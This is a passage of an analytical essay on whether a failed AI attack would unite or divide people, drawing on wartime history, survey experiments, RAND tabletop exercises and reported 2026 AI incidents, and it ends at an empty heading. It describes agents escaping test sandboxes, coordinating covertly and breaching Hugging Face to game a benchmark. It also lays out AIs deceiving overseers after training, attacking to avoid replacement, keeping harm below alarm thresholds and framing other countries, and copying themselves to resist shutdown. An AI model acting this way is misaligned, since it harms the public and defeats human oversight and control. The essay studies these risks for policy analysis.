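CBS News' *Negotiation push for U.S.-Iran deal punctuated by threats to resume fighting* reports that he said this while Iranian negotiators were in Qatar discussing terms. The government that remained after the killings could still make threats and negotiate.

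Attackers who kill leaders hope that the rest will lose the ability to coordinate or the wish to continue. An established state has deputies and rules of succession, so it can usually coordinate again soon. Whether its people want to continue depends on what they learn from the death. A president who flees, as the Afghan president did in 2021, shows his soldiers that he thinks the cause is lost, but they get no such signal when the enemy kills a leader at his post, even if many of them disliked him.

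Killing leaders can also remove the people able to end a war. Pétain could stop the French army with a radio speech, and the Japanese emperor could order a surrender that his officers mostly obeyed. A new leader who took power because the enemy killed his father may find it harder to offer concessions.

In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed, since whether a bullet or bomb hits its target is largely luck. Killing an autocrat made a move towards democracy about 13 percentage points more likely. In countries already at war, killing the leader tended to intensify small conflicts and may have shortened large ones. These findings may not apply to foreign air strikes, because most of the attackers in the data were individuals or small groups, and a foreign attack gives the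 successor an outside enemy to blame.

Researchers disagree about how well armed groups survive the loss of a leader. Bryan Price found in 2012 that terrorist groups that lost their leader died out sooner than others, while Jenna Jordan found in 2009 that large, old and religious groups usually survived. Hamas lost its leader Yahya Sinwar in October 2024 and fought for another year. Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire two months after Nasrallah's death, by which time Israel had also destroyed much of its arsenal. It was at war with Israel again in March 2026.

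### Bombs without soldiers

Ukrainians and Iranians were both bombed, but only Ukrainians had to consider who would govern them afterwards. After Russian troops left Bucha, a town near Kyiv, Ukrainian officials found more than 400 bodies. OSW's *A grim reality and a brighter future* connects Ukrainians' readiness to endure with their fear of occupation. Dill and colleagues found that people rejected Russian control more firmly than any other outcome.

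No foreign army was going to occupy Tehran, so Iranians could stay at home, resent both sides and wait. This gave the government some protection, because it needed only enough loyal men to launch missiles and police the streets. A ground invasion would have demanded far more from the public. It might have caused the mass defections that Russia hoped for in Ukraine, or led people to volunteer to fight, as many Ukrainians did.

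An attacker that only bombs also needs the victim's consent to inspect the damage. In the autumn of 2026, more than a year after the first strikes, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said the country would not let international inspectors into the bombed nuclear sites until the war had "permanently ended," CBS News reports in *Iranian official rules out U.N. inspections of damaged nuclear sites*.

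## Would an AI attack that fails unite people against it? The arguments

Iranians knew who was bombing them in 2025 and 2026 and could guess what the attackers wanted, but victims of an AI attack might know neither. No AI attack on the scale of Pearl Harbor has happened yet, so the debate about how people would respond relies on analogies, surveys about cyberattacks and a few exercises with officials.

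People disagree about whether a *partial AI strike*, a harmful attack by an AI system that leaves people able to respond, is likely to happen. They also disagree about whether it would serve as a *warning shot*, a harmful but survivable event that could persuade people of a larger danger. A strike could kill thousands of people without convincing anyone that worse might follow.

### Too weak to frighten, too strong to stop

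The argument against expecting a partial strike is that an AI system trying to take power from people would at first be too weak to do much damage, and later would be strong enough to win. Few systems would be in between, and those might be smart enough to wait. The people who argued this around 2020 defined a warning shot strictly, as an event that changed the minds of more than half of those who had dismissed the danger.

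The usual reply is that hurting a country takes far less power than conquering it. Al-Qaeda killed thousands of people in the United States but could never have conquered it. AI systems may also have different goals. Some might embezzle money or threaten their users, and military ones might refuse orders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, so systems far too weak to take power sometimes attack anyway.

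Much of the disagreement comes from different views of how many doubters a warning shot has to convince. If it has to convince only a tenth of them, a series of small failures might be enough. Convincing half would probably take an AI trying to seize a country, because doubters could dismiss anything smaller as one faulty product.

The small failures may also disappear. Developers train their systems to stop the bad behaviour they can see. If that works on everything except deception, any systems that still misbehave will do so only when they expect to get away with it. A few years of frequent, minor incidents could then be followed by a quiet period that looks like success.

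### The first to strike

A different argument for expecting partial strikes is that the attacker most likely to strike first is the one with the worst judgement. Suppose several hostile AI systems each need ten years of preparation to have a good chance of winning. They estimate this time correctly on average, but with a standard deviation of two years, and each attacks when it thinks it is ready. The first attack then comes from the most overconfident system. With $n$ systems it comes on average after

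$$10-2k_n$$

years, where $k_n$ is how many standard deviations the lowest of $n$ independent estimates typically lies below the mean. It is about 0.85 for three systems, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand.

| Hostile systems | First attack, if their errors are independent | First attack, if nine-tenths of the variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 years | 9.5 years |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 9.0 years |
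| 1,000 | 3.5 years | 8.0 years |

With a thousand independent systems, the first attack comes six and a half years too early and probably fails. The last column is less reassuring because many AI systems are copies of one model, or of models trained on much the same data, and so are likely to make the same mistakes. A thousand copies that misjudge their chances in the same way behave almost like a single system, and if they are all too cautious, none of them attacks early.

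The calculation also assumes that the time needed to prepare stays the same. If AI improves quickly, a newer system might need only one year and be ready before the overconfident older ones act. The argument for expecting early, clumsy attacks is therefore strongest if progress is gradual and AI systems differ widely from each other.

### An AI that expects to be replaced

Japan attacked in 1941 partly because its oil was running out and its position would only get worse. An AI system could face similar pressure if its developer plans to replace it with a newer model, or if a rival system might find and destroy it.

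Let winning be worth 1 to the AI and a failed attack 0. If it attacks now, it wins with probability $p$. If it waits, it has a probability $r$ of staying in use and undiscovered until it is ready, and then wins with probability $P$. If it is replaced in the meantime, it gets $v$, the value of that outcome by its own standards. It attacks now if

$$p>rP+(1-r)v.$$

Suppose that $p$ is 2%, $P$ is 80% and the AI has only a 2% chance of lasting until it is ready. If being replaced is worth nothing to it, waiting is worth 1.6% as much as victory and attacking now is worth 2%, so it attacks despite a 98% chance of failure. If being replaced is worth even 5% as much as victory, waiting is worth about 6.5% and it does not attack.

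So an AI would attack out of desperation only if it were almost certain of being replaced and placed almost no value on what happened afterwards. An AI whose successor will pursue the same aims has little reason to risk an attack. Developers can influence that value, $v$, more easily than a government can change what another country wants. For example, they might promise to preserve old models instead of deleting them, but this would help only with systems that cared about being preserved and believed the promise.

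### Why people might shrug

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than people, would kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." On their view, a disaster that people survived would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it.

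Their example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could use the disaster to argue for building more powerful AI. They could say that the danger was bad people all along, and that they must hurry to build an AI that can stop pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the AI into helping, the companies could say that a smarter AI would not have been fooled.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how people get used to warning signs. AI systems have already lied, cheated and tried to escape in tests, and the public has mostly ignored it. People easily dismiss the first attempt because it is feeble, and the next one no longer seems new to them. A near miss can reassure people as easily as alarm them, since they can say that nothing bad happened.

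The confusion after a real disaster could have the same effect. Suppose an AI that ran intensive-care equipment killed patients in many hospitals. One hospital might first blame a power failure and another a faulty update, while each hospital's lawyers looked for explanations that protected it. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

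Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is COVID-19. Experts still disagree about whether a laboratory leak started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a remote chance of a leak should have been enough to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. But in August 2025 such research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world, and the subject had become partisan.

This precedent supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. Governments responded to the virus itself by closing much of their economies and paying for vaccines that were ready within a year. They did much less about a possible cause that nobody could prove. After an AI disaster, a government might similarly spend heavily to repair hospitals and power grids but leave AI development alone.

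Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, mobilized Americans without hurting anyone. When the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, Americans already knew in principle that the Soviets had hydrogen bombs and had tested a long-range missile, but the satellite made those facts frightening. Within a year Congress had passed a large education bill, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was about three times its earlier level. The United States responded by speeding up its own technological development, and an AI attack that people blamed on a foreign power could likewise persuade a government that it needed stronger AI.

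In 1941, building more weapons was clearly a way to resist the attacker. After an AI attack, a backlash could mean restricting AI or building more of it for defence. A campaigner for restrictions and a general who wanted better AI weapons might both say the country had woken up to the threat.

### Why people might unite

The opposing view is that a visible attack would be hard to ignore. The 9/11 attacks killed fewer Americans than die on the roads in a typical month, yet the United States fought two wars because of them. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 killed about 30 people in its first months, and the following year Italians voted in a referendum against nuclear power. People also seem to mind deaths caused by self-driving cars more than deaths caused by human drivers. A company might insist that its system had malfunctioned rather than rebelled, but grieving families and reporters would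 have little reason to care about the difference.

An AI also lacks some of the protections human attackers have, because no nation would rally to defend it and no population would suffer if governments destroyed it. Every government that wanted to stay in power would have a reason to oppose a system that took orders from nobody.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves cite the overthrow of Iraq's government after 9/11 as a harsh response to a minor disaster. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them the opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians could use a small AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, if enough people in governments had prepared for it. NSC-68 also fits this pattern, since officials wrote it before the Korean War began. Both cases suggest that the response to a shock often follows an existing plan, but neither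 shows that a shock teaches the right lesson.

Campaigners for AI restrictions therefore have good reason to prepare before an attack, but AI companies and the armed forces will also have plans, and more money to carry them out.

### What people want after a cyberattack

Most evidence on how people would react to a cyberattack comes from survey experiments, in which researchers describe an imaginary attack, vary its details at random and ask respondents what the government should do.

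Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that people are less willing to retaliate against a cyberattack than against a physical attack with the same effects, according to *Responding to Uncertainty*. Researchers disagree about why. Harm done through a computer may feel less violent, or people may fear what a cyberwar would do to them.

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, tested whether deaths close the gap. In October 2018 they recruited 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel and randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups each watched a different realistic television news report about terrorists attacking a railway, and the fifth saw no report. In two reports a train derailed, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In the other two, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from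 passengers' credit cards. One report in each pair described a cyberattack by an unidentified attacker, and the other described a conventional attack.

Everyone then rated their support for missile strikes and cyberattacks against the attacker's military and civilian targets on a scale from 1 to 6. The lethal cyberattack produced about as much support as the lethal conventional attack. Support after the credit-card cyberattack was about 0.4 points lower. Britons and Israelis accounted for this difference, while Americans gave similar answers whichever report they saw.

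The experiment is evidence that people are less eager to retaliate when they learn that nobody died. It does not show that a lethal attack raised support for retaliation, because people who had seen no report were just as keen on it. Shandler and colleagues suspected that these people were imagining something terrible, and a follow-up survey of 737 people confirmed this.

Economic harm can also provoke people if it is large enough. In an experiment by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, described in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), billions of dollars of damage drew about the same retaliation as several deaths. Many deaths drew the most drastic responses.

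Shandler and colleagues also asked about feelings and found that all four reports raised both anger and anxiety. They estimate that anger over a cyberattack raised support for retaliation by about 0.1 points on a six-point scale, a small effect. Unlike Jennifer Lerner after 9/11, they did not assign anger at random, so something else could have affected both anger and support. Neither study provides much evidence on how long the anger lasts.

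These experiments are a limited guide to AI attacks. People sacrifice nothing by supporting a missile strike in a survey, but giving up useful AI systems would be a sacrifice. The reports also described terrorists, and missiles are of little use against a program running in data centres in several countries, perhaps including one's own.

### Who did it, and whom to hate

Doubt about who carried out an attack weakens the demand for retaliation. For *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios that varied the suspected country, how certain intelligence agencies were, the form of retaliation and the risk of escalation. In a typical question, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), the agencies might be 70% certain that China was responsible in one scenario and 40% certain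 that it was Britain in the other. People supported retaliation less when the agencies were less certain, but how much less depended on the suspected country.

Agreement between politicians can make up for some of the doubt. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that people supported retaliation more when both American parties agreed on who was responsible. American deaths greatly increased support for air strikes. After the Madrid bombings of 2004, Spain had many deaths but no such agreement. If an AI attack happened while one party was close to the AI companies and the other was hostile to them, the parties might well disagree about whether to blame the machine or its human users.

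The public may need a familiar kind of enemy before it recognizes an attack. *Replication Data for: Public Opinion & Cyber-Terrorism* reports that people avoided calling an attack terrorism if the attacker was unknown or a group of hackers. The project, by Shandler, had about 3,000 respondents in three countries.

Anger can persist without a clear target. Shandler and colleagues cite research on displaced aggression, in which angry people support harsh action against others who had nothing to do with the attack or merely resemble the attackers. Examples include the internment of Japanese Americans in 1942 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. After an AI attack, people might turn on the company that built the system, which at least bears some responsibility, but also on the company's home country or engineers whose families came from there.

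A machine might be harder to hate than Japan or al-Qaeda, because it has no leader to put on a poster and no crowds cheering its victory. If the company that built the system says it has been deleted and its successor is safe, people who want justice can punish only the company. They would probably ask for lawsuits and safety rules, as they do after a plane crash, rather than mobilization. Those measures could still reduce the danger, but only if investigators found out what had gone wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they could, since developers often do not understand why their systems behave as they do. By contrast, when a fire killed three astronauts in Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, identified the probable cause and changed the design.

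### RAND's exercise with a rogue AI

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that often works for the government, simulated an AI attack in a game. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs, beginning in the spring of 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 players in total, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

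In the first round, a huge cyberattack had taken control of vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knew their goal.

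In the first round, players could not choose a response without knowing who had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help, so acting on a wrong guess would have ruled out the response they needed.

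They looked for measures that made sense no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots. The threat of further attacks made them more willing to take aggressive action.

Once players in all four runs knew the attacker was an AI, they wanted international cooperation, including with China, and thought a private channel to Beijing should already exist. This is the best available support for the view that an AI attack would unite governments. However, the designers had told the players that an AI was responsible, and nobody had a reason to dispute it. A real government would have to convince other countries that the AI had acted on its own, and their leaders might suspect that this was a cover story for an American weapon.

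No run included a real Chinese official or company, and no player faced real consequences for a decision. The players were few, and most were specialists who already took AI seriously. The results are better evidence of which questions officials would ask than of what a country would do.

The players in two runs also disagreed about what the public should do. Some wanted citizens to help, as in civil defence, perhaps by destroying robots that might be dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck machines the country needed. A government at war knows what to ask of volunteers, but here even the experts could not agree.

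At least some players in every run wanted to keep AI research going during the crisis, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on RAND's later exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In that scenario the attackers were instead criminals who misused a government-backed AI model, so the officials faced a human enemy and a technology that their own state had supported.

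### Switching it off

An AI attacker, unlike the German army, could in principle be switched off. If that were easy, a partial strike might end within hours, and much of the anger might fade soon after. A continuing threat probably helped sustain the rally in Ukraine, but after a brief AI attack and a successful shutdown, people might feel that the safeguards had worked.

If the system had copied itself widely, switching it off would be much harder, because destroying one copy would leave the others to continue the attack. Players in every RAND run doubted that the United States could shut down the machines at risk on a wide scale. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable or how to reach the companies that ran them, some of which were abroad. Their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would destroy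 electronics over a wide area. In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they needed to coordinate these actions.

That last problem affects the risk of *collapse*, because frightened people need to know that their leaders are still there. An attacker that controlled the networks could block a message like Zelensky's 2022 video, or send out a convincing fake in which the president told everyone to give up.

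### Living off the system that attacks you

The victims of past attacks did not depend on the attacker for their electricity or their pay. A society that has handed much of its work to AI might. In that case the response could do more economic damage than the attack. Suppose an attack destroys 1% of output and switching off the affected systems costs 14% of the rest. Output then falls to

$$0.99\times0.86\approx0.85$$

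of its earlier level, and the share of output devoted to the response has to rise by a factor of about 1.17 just to keep the effort where it was. The attack alone would have required a factor of 1.01.

Nuclear power shows how dependence on a technology can affect a country's response to a disaster. Italy, which got only a few per cent of its electricity from nuclear plants, had closed them all by 1990, four years after the Chernobyl accident. France, which got about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants, kept its reactors. The countries also differed in other ways, including France's nuclear weapons programme and more centralized state, but nuclear power would have been far harder for France to give up. If the same holds for AI, an attack soon would be more likely to produce strict limits than a similar attack ten years later, when more of the economy will probably depend on AI.

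Americans already seem to feel this kind of dependence. In a survey of about 1,000 people reported by The Washington Post, many would not endorse digital retaliation even for a cyberattack as damaging as an air strike. One common reason was that the United States relies on the internet more than its enemies do and would suffer more in a long exchange.

A shutdown would also face the problem Harrison describes for loyalty in wartime. If most firms switch off their AI systems, the few that keep using them can undercut the rest. As more firms cheat, obeying becomes more expensive and inspectors can check a smaller share of the cheats. Past some point the shutdown would collapse as a war effort does, even if nearly everyone agreed it was a good idea.

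The attacker's terms could matter here too. If an AI only destroyed things, people would have as little reason to defect to it as ethnic Russians had to defect to Hitler. But if it kept paying and supplying the people who worked for it, they would have a reason to settle with it, as France had with Germany in 1940.

### States that own AI

Governments would also respond to an AI attack as rivals. A country that restricted its own AI would worry that others would not do the same, and the country where the attacking system came from would have a strong motive to deny it. Doubts about the system's origin, real or feigned, could give other governments an excuse to wait, as Putin's denials did over Crimea.

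Shared danger has brought rivals together before. The Soviet Union and the United States distrusted each other but fought Germany as allies after it had attacked or declared war on both. An AI attack that hurt only one country would give the others less reason to join the fight against it. Some might even try to take advantage. The players in RAND's game worried about this and asked for ways to deter other states from using the crisis to launch attacks of their own.

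A worldwide attack would avoid some of this, because every government would have lost citizens. Whether states unite therefore depends partly on how many countries the attack hits, as well as how many people it kills.

### An attacker that has read the history

Current AI systems learn from enormous collections of text, including accounts of Pearl Harbor and 9/11 and studies of public opinion. An AI planning an attack could use this knowledge to keep the response small. The surveys suggest that deaths and a known attacker make people want to retaliate, while thefts and disruptions of unclear origin do so much less. A patient AI could therefore do harm gradually, keep each incident too small to cause alarm, and plant evidence implicating a country that people already distrust.

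Human attackers have sometimes chosen the size of an attack carefully, as Sadat did in 1973. But Japan and al-Qaeda attacked despite internal warnings about the American response, because their leaders wanted something badly enough to believe a more hopeful forecast. An AI might be less prone to wishful thinking, or it might learn it from human writing.

An AI that could accurately judge people's reactions would be less likely to launch an attack that visibly failed. The partial strikes that people notice would therefore come mostly from systems with poor judgement, which are also the most likely to kill people openly and cause a backlash. Whether the backlash helped protect against more careful systems would depend on whether people blamed the system that attacked or the way companies build all AI systems.

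## How publics, firms and governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to score well on a test, not to hurt anyone. Nobody died, and Hugging Face lost a limited amount of private data. The break-in is the nearest thing so far to a partial AI strike, though it fits that term only very loosely. Companies, officials and pollsters all reacted to it.

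OpenAI was using 898 tasks to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, then looked for answers on other companies' systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026).

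Much of this achieved nothing, since most of the agents already had an answer that would have counted. They carried on because they had read that the test also checked how an answer was reached, but OpenAI's version didn't. Some agents refused to take part. One held off running unauthorized code until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

One OpenAI team had noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. Wohlstetter found a similar failure in the American government before Pearl Harbor. OpenAI also had monitoring software that would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but was not running it on these tests.

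OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Others had used the phrase within days, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

### July and August: the companies

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. It had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own software on 20 July and published its first account the next day (OpenAI, 2026), five days after Hugging Face's announcement. An AI system that its developer had no record of would have been much harder to trace.

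Within three days, OpenAI was under pressure to release more information, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defences, ITPro reported in *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for independent testing and incident disclosure to be compulsory. Three federal cybersecurity bodies had no immediate comment (Patria.cz's *Autonomní agent AI se při bezpečnostním testu vymkl kontrole, uvedla OpenAI*).

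Some experts were unimpressed. Marcus Hutchins, a hacker and security specialist, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was publicity first and an apology second. An engineer quoted by Patria.cz said his firm had already seen similar results from its own agents, without the newest models. He meant this as a warning, but it also makes the event sound less remarkable.

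The companies did more than the government that summer. OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible and moved staff to safety work. On 18 August it said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run. When a serious alarm goes off, its staff must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. It suspended outside cyber tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments.

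These pauses delayed the companies' work and cost them money, but they were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI published its "warning shot" statement on 26 August and restarted the big training run two days later. On 3 September it began releasing Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest cyber-risk category, but restricted what most customers could do with it.

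### September: warnings, inquiries and "brakes"

In September the debate spread beyond the AI industry. Several current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone, and an employees' letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" addressed the pace of AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. He committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk agreed that AI should be slowed.

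Politicians disagreed about whether to restrict AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and President Trump rejected it, arguing that America should lead the AI race, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, joined the calls for a pause (Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*).

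Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in in early September. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition regulator, was investigating the large AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the investigation may not have been a response to the incident.

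On 20 September, in another incident at OpenAI, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. By 25 September the company had said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. News agencies disagreed about the cause of the pause, which the Associated Press linked to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October.

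On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. This was a step towards the private line to Beijing that RAND's players had wanted in place before a crisis. But the next day Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes."

On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and Trump told reporters it would let the companies "self-police" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll*, 2026). He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax" (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In early October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge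 of a "Super Intelligence Force."

### Polls before and after July

The best test of how the public responded is a question that pollsters asked in the same words before and after the break-in. Quinnipiac asked one about whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. The earlier results are in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and the September result is in its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared how concerned people were in 2023 and in September 2026 about human extinction.

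| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
| AI among top five issues (Navigator Research) | 7% (December 2025) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (October) |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
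| The same, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

Americans had become more negative about AI well before the break-in. Gallup found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported this in late July, so most of the interviews probably took place before OpenAI's disclosure. Quinnipiac found a large rise in negative views in the year to March and no clear change after that.

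AI did become more important to people relative to other issues. The share of Americans who put it among their top five issues doubled between August and October, after rising only four points in the previous eight months. The timing suggests that the September warnings had more effect than the July break-in, although those giving the warnings could cite the break-in. The pattern fits Brody's account of presidential approval, in which the public mostly takes its cue from what prominent people are saying. Even in October, AI was far behind the cost of living, which 61% chose.

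Several autumn polls have no earlier result to compare with. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in late September and 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. On 13–15 September, right after Amodei's essay, the firm Public First found that 48% of Americans would pause AI development and 31% would continue, according to Blaze Media. Public First also surveyed Canada and four European countries. By Digi24's figures, about half of respondents supported a pause, from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, though Digi24 describes this as a majority.

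People also differ about what they fear from AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing it on their own, even though agents had attacked a company two months earlier without being told to. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that people would conclude from an AI disaster that the danger was bad people. The poll partly supports this, but nobody asked the question before July, so it is unclear whether the attack changed opinion.

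People agree more broadly on policy than on the danger. In the same poll, 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In Georgia, 61% of Republican voters and 82% of Democrats told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving it to the companies. This support is easy to express, since most respondents would not expect to pay for the regulation themselves.

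### A Chinese ship with the wrong cargo

In mid-September CNN reported a more dangerous mistake, made in the spring at the height of the war with Iran. An analyst working for American special forces had asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely answered that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the answer as a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command.

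American forces prepared to board the Chinese ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials re-examined the report and cancelled the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN's four sources said the plan was an armed boarding, not an attack to sink the vessel, and that similar errors had happened before. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) accurately calls the planned operation an intercept.

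The story drew little reaction. Neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command in Hawaii issued a statement, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The danger was months old when the story came out, the sources were anonymous, and nobody had been hurt. The incident also looked like a familiar mistake, an analyst's carelessness, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face involved software acting in a way few people had seen before.

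An AI error can do great harm without making anyone angry at the AI. If the boarding had gone ahead, people in both countries would have seen armed Americans on a Chinese ship. The chatbot's part might have emerged only months later, if at all, and by then the two governments could have been in a real crisis.

### The November outages

On 12 November Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world, and full recovery took more than 24 hours. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departures in the United States, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights. Problems followed at JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency's internal network.

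Officials contradicted each other about the cause within days.

- On 14 November the head of the FAA said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related." Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with AI agents or cyberattacks. Both statements are in IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026).
- On 16 November the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on Fox News that AI had probably caused the outages. His source was an unnamed person in the technology industry. He was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack (Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026)).
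- On 17 November Senator Mark Warner said AI seemed to be playing a role because it finds security flaws so quickly that companies have to rush out repairs.
- Clayton, the intelligence director, blamed the patching and upgrading of old systems, and Trump told reporters, "It's fine." Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) has both remarks along with Warner's.

Some of these accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "AI caused it" can mean that an AI system attacked the network, that software written by AI broke something, or that AI exposed so many flaws that people made mistakes fixing them. Microsoft and the FAA mainly denied the first. Digital Journal's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026), an AFP report, favours the third explanation, combined with ageing equipment. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026),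 which relays The Guardian's reporting, also blames rushed repairs and calls the timing a coincidence.

Yet the two largest failures fit that explanation poorly. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect introduced in July that nobody noticed until traffic rose. The FAA's old equipment became unstable under a flood of connection attempts while a contractor was installing a new router in Arkansas. Both accounts were preliminary. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, told the Los Angeles Times that a common cause seemed very unlikely but that he could not rule it out. Walker (2026) similarly says in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the outages were probably separate but the weaknesses behind them might be connected.

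The public mostly took precautions. People in the United States and Britain bought generators and emergency supplies, and conspiracy theories spread online. The anthrax letters of 2001 had a similar effect, because nobody could say who was responsible for them either. The outages disrupted far more lives than the Hugging Face break-in, but people had nobody to be angry with because there was no agreed culprit.

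The episode also gives a fair idea of how the opening hours of a real AI attack might go. RAND's players could not choose a response until they knew who had attacked. In November there was no attack, and intelligence agencies were telling the government so, but a cabinet secretary still went on television and blamed AI, relying on what an acquaintance had said.

### Against 1941 and 2001

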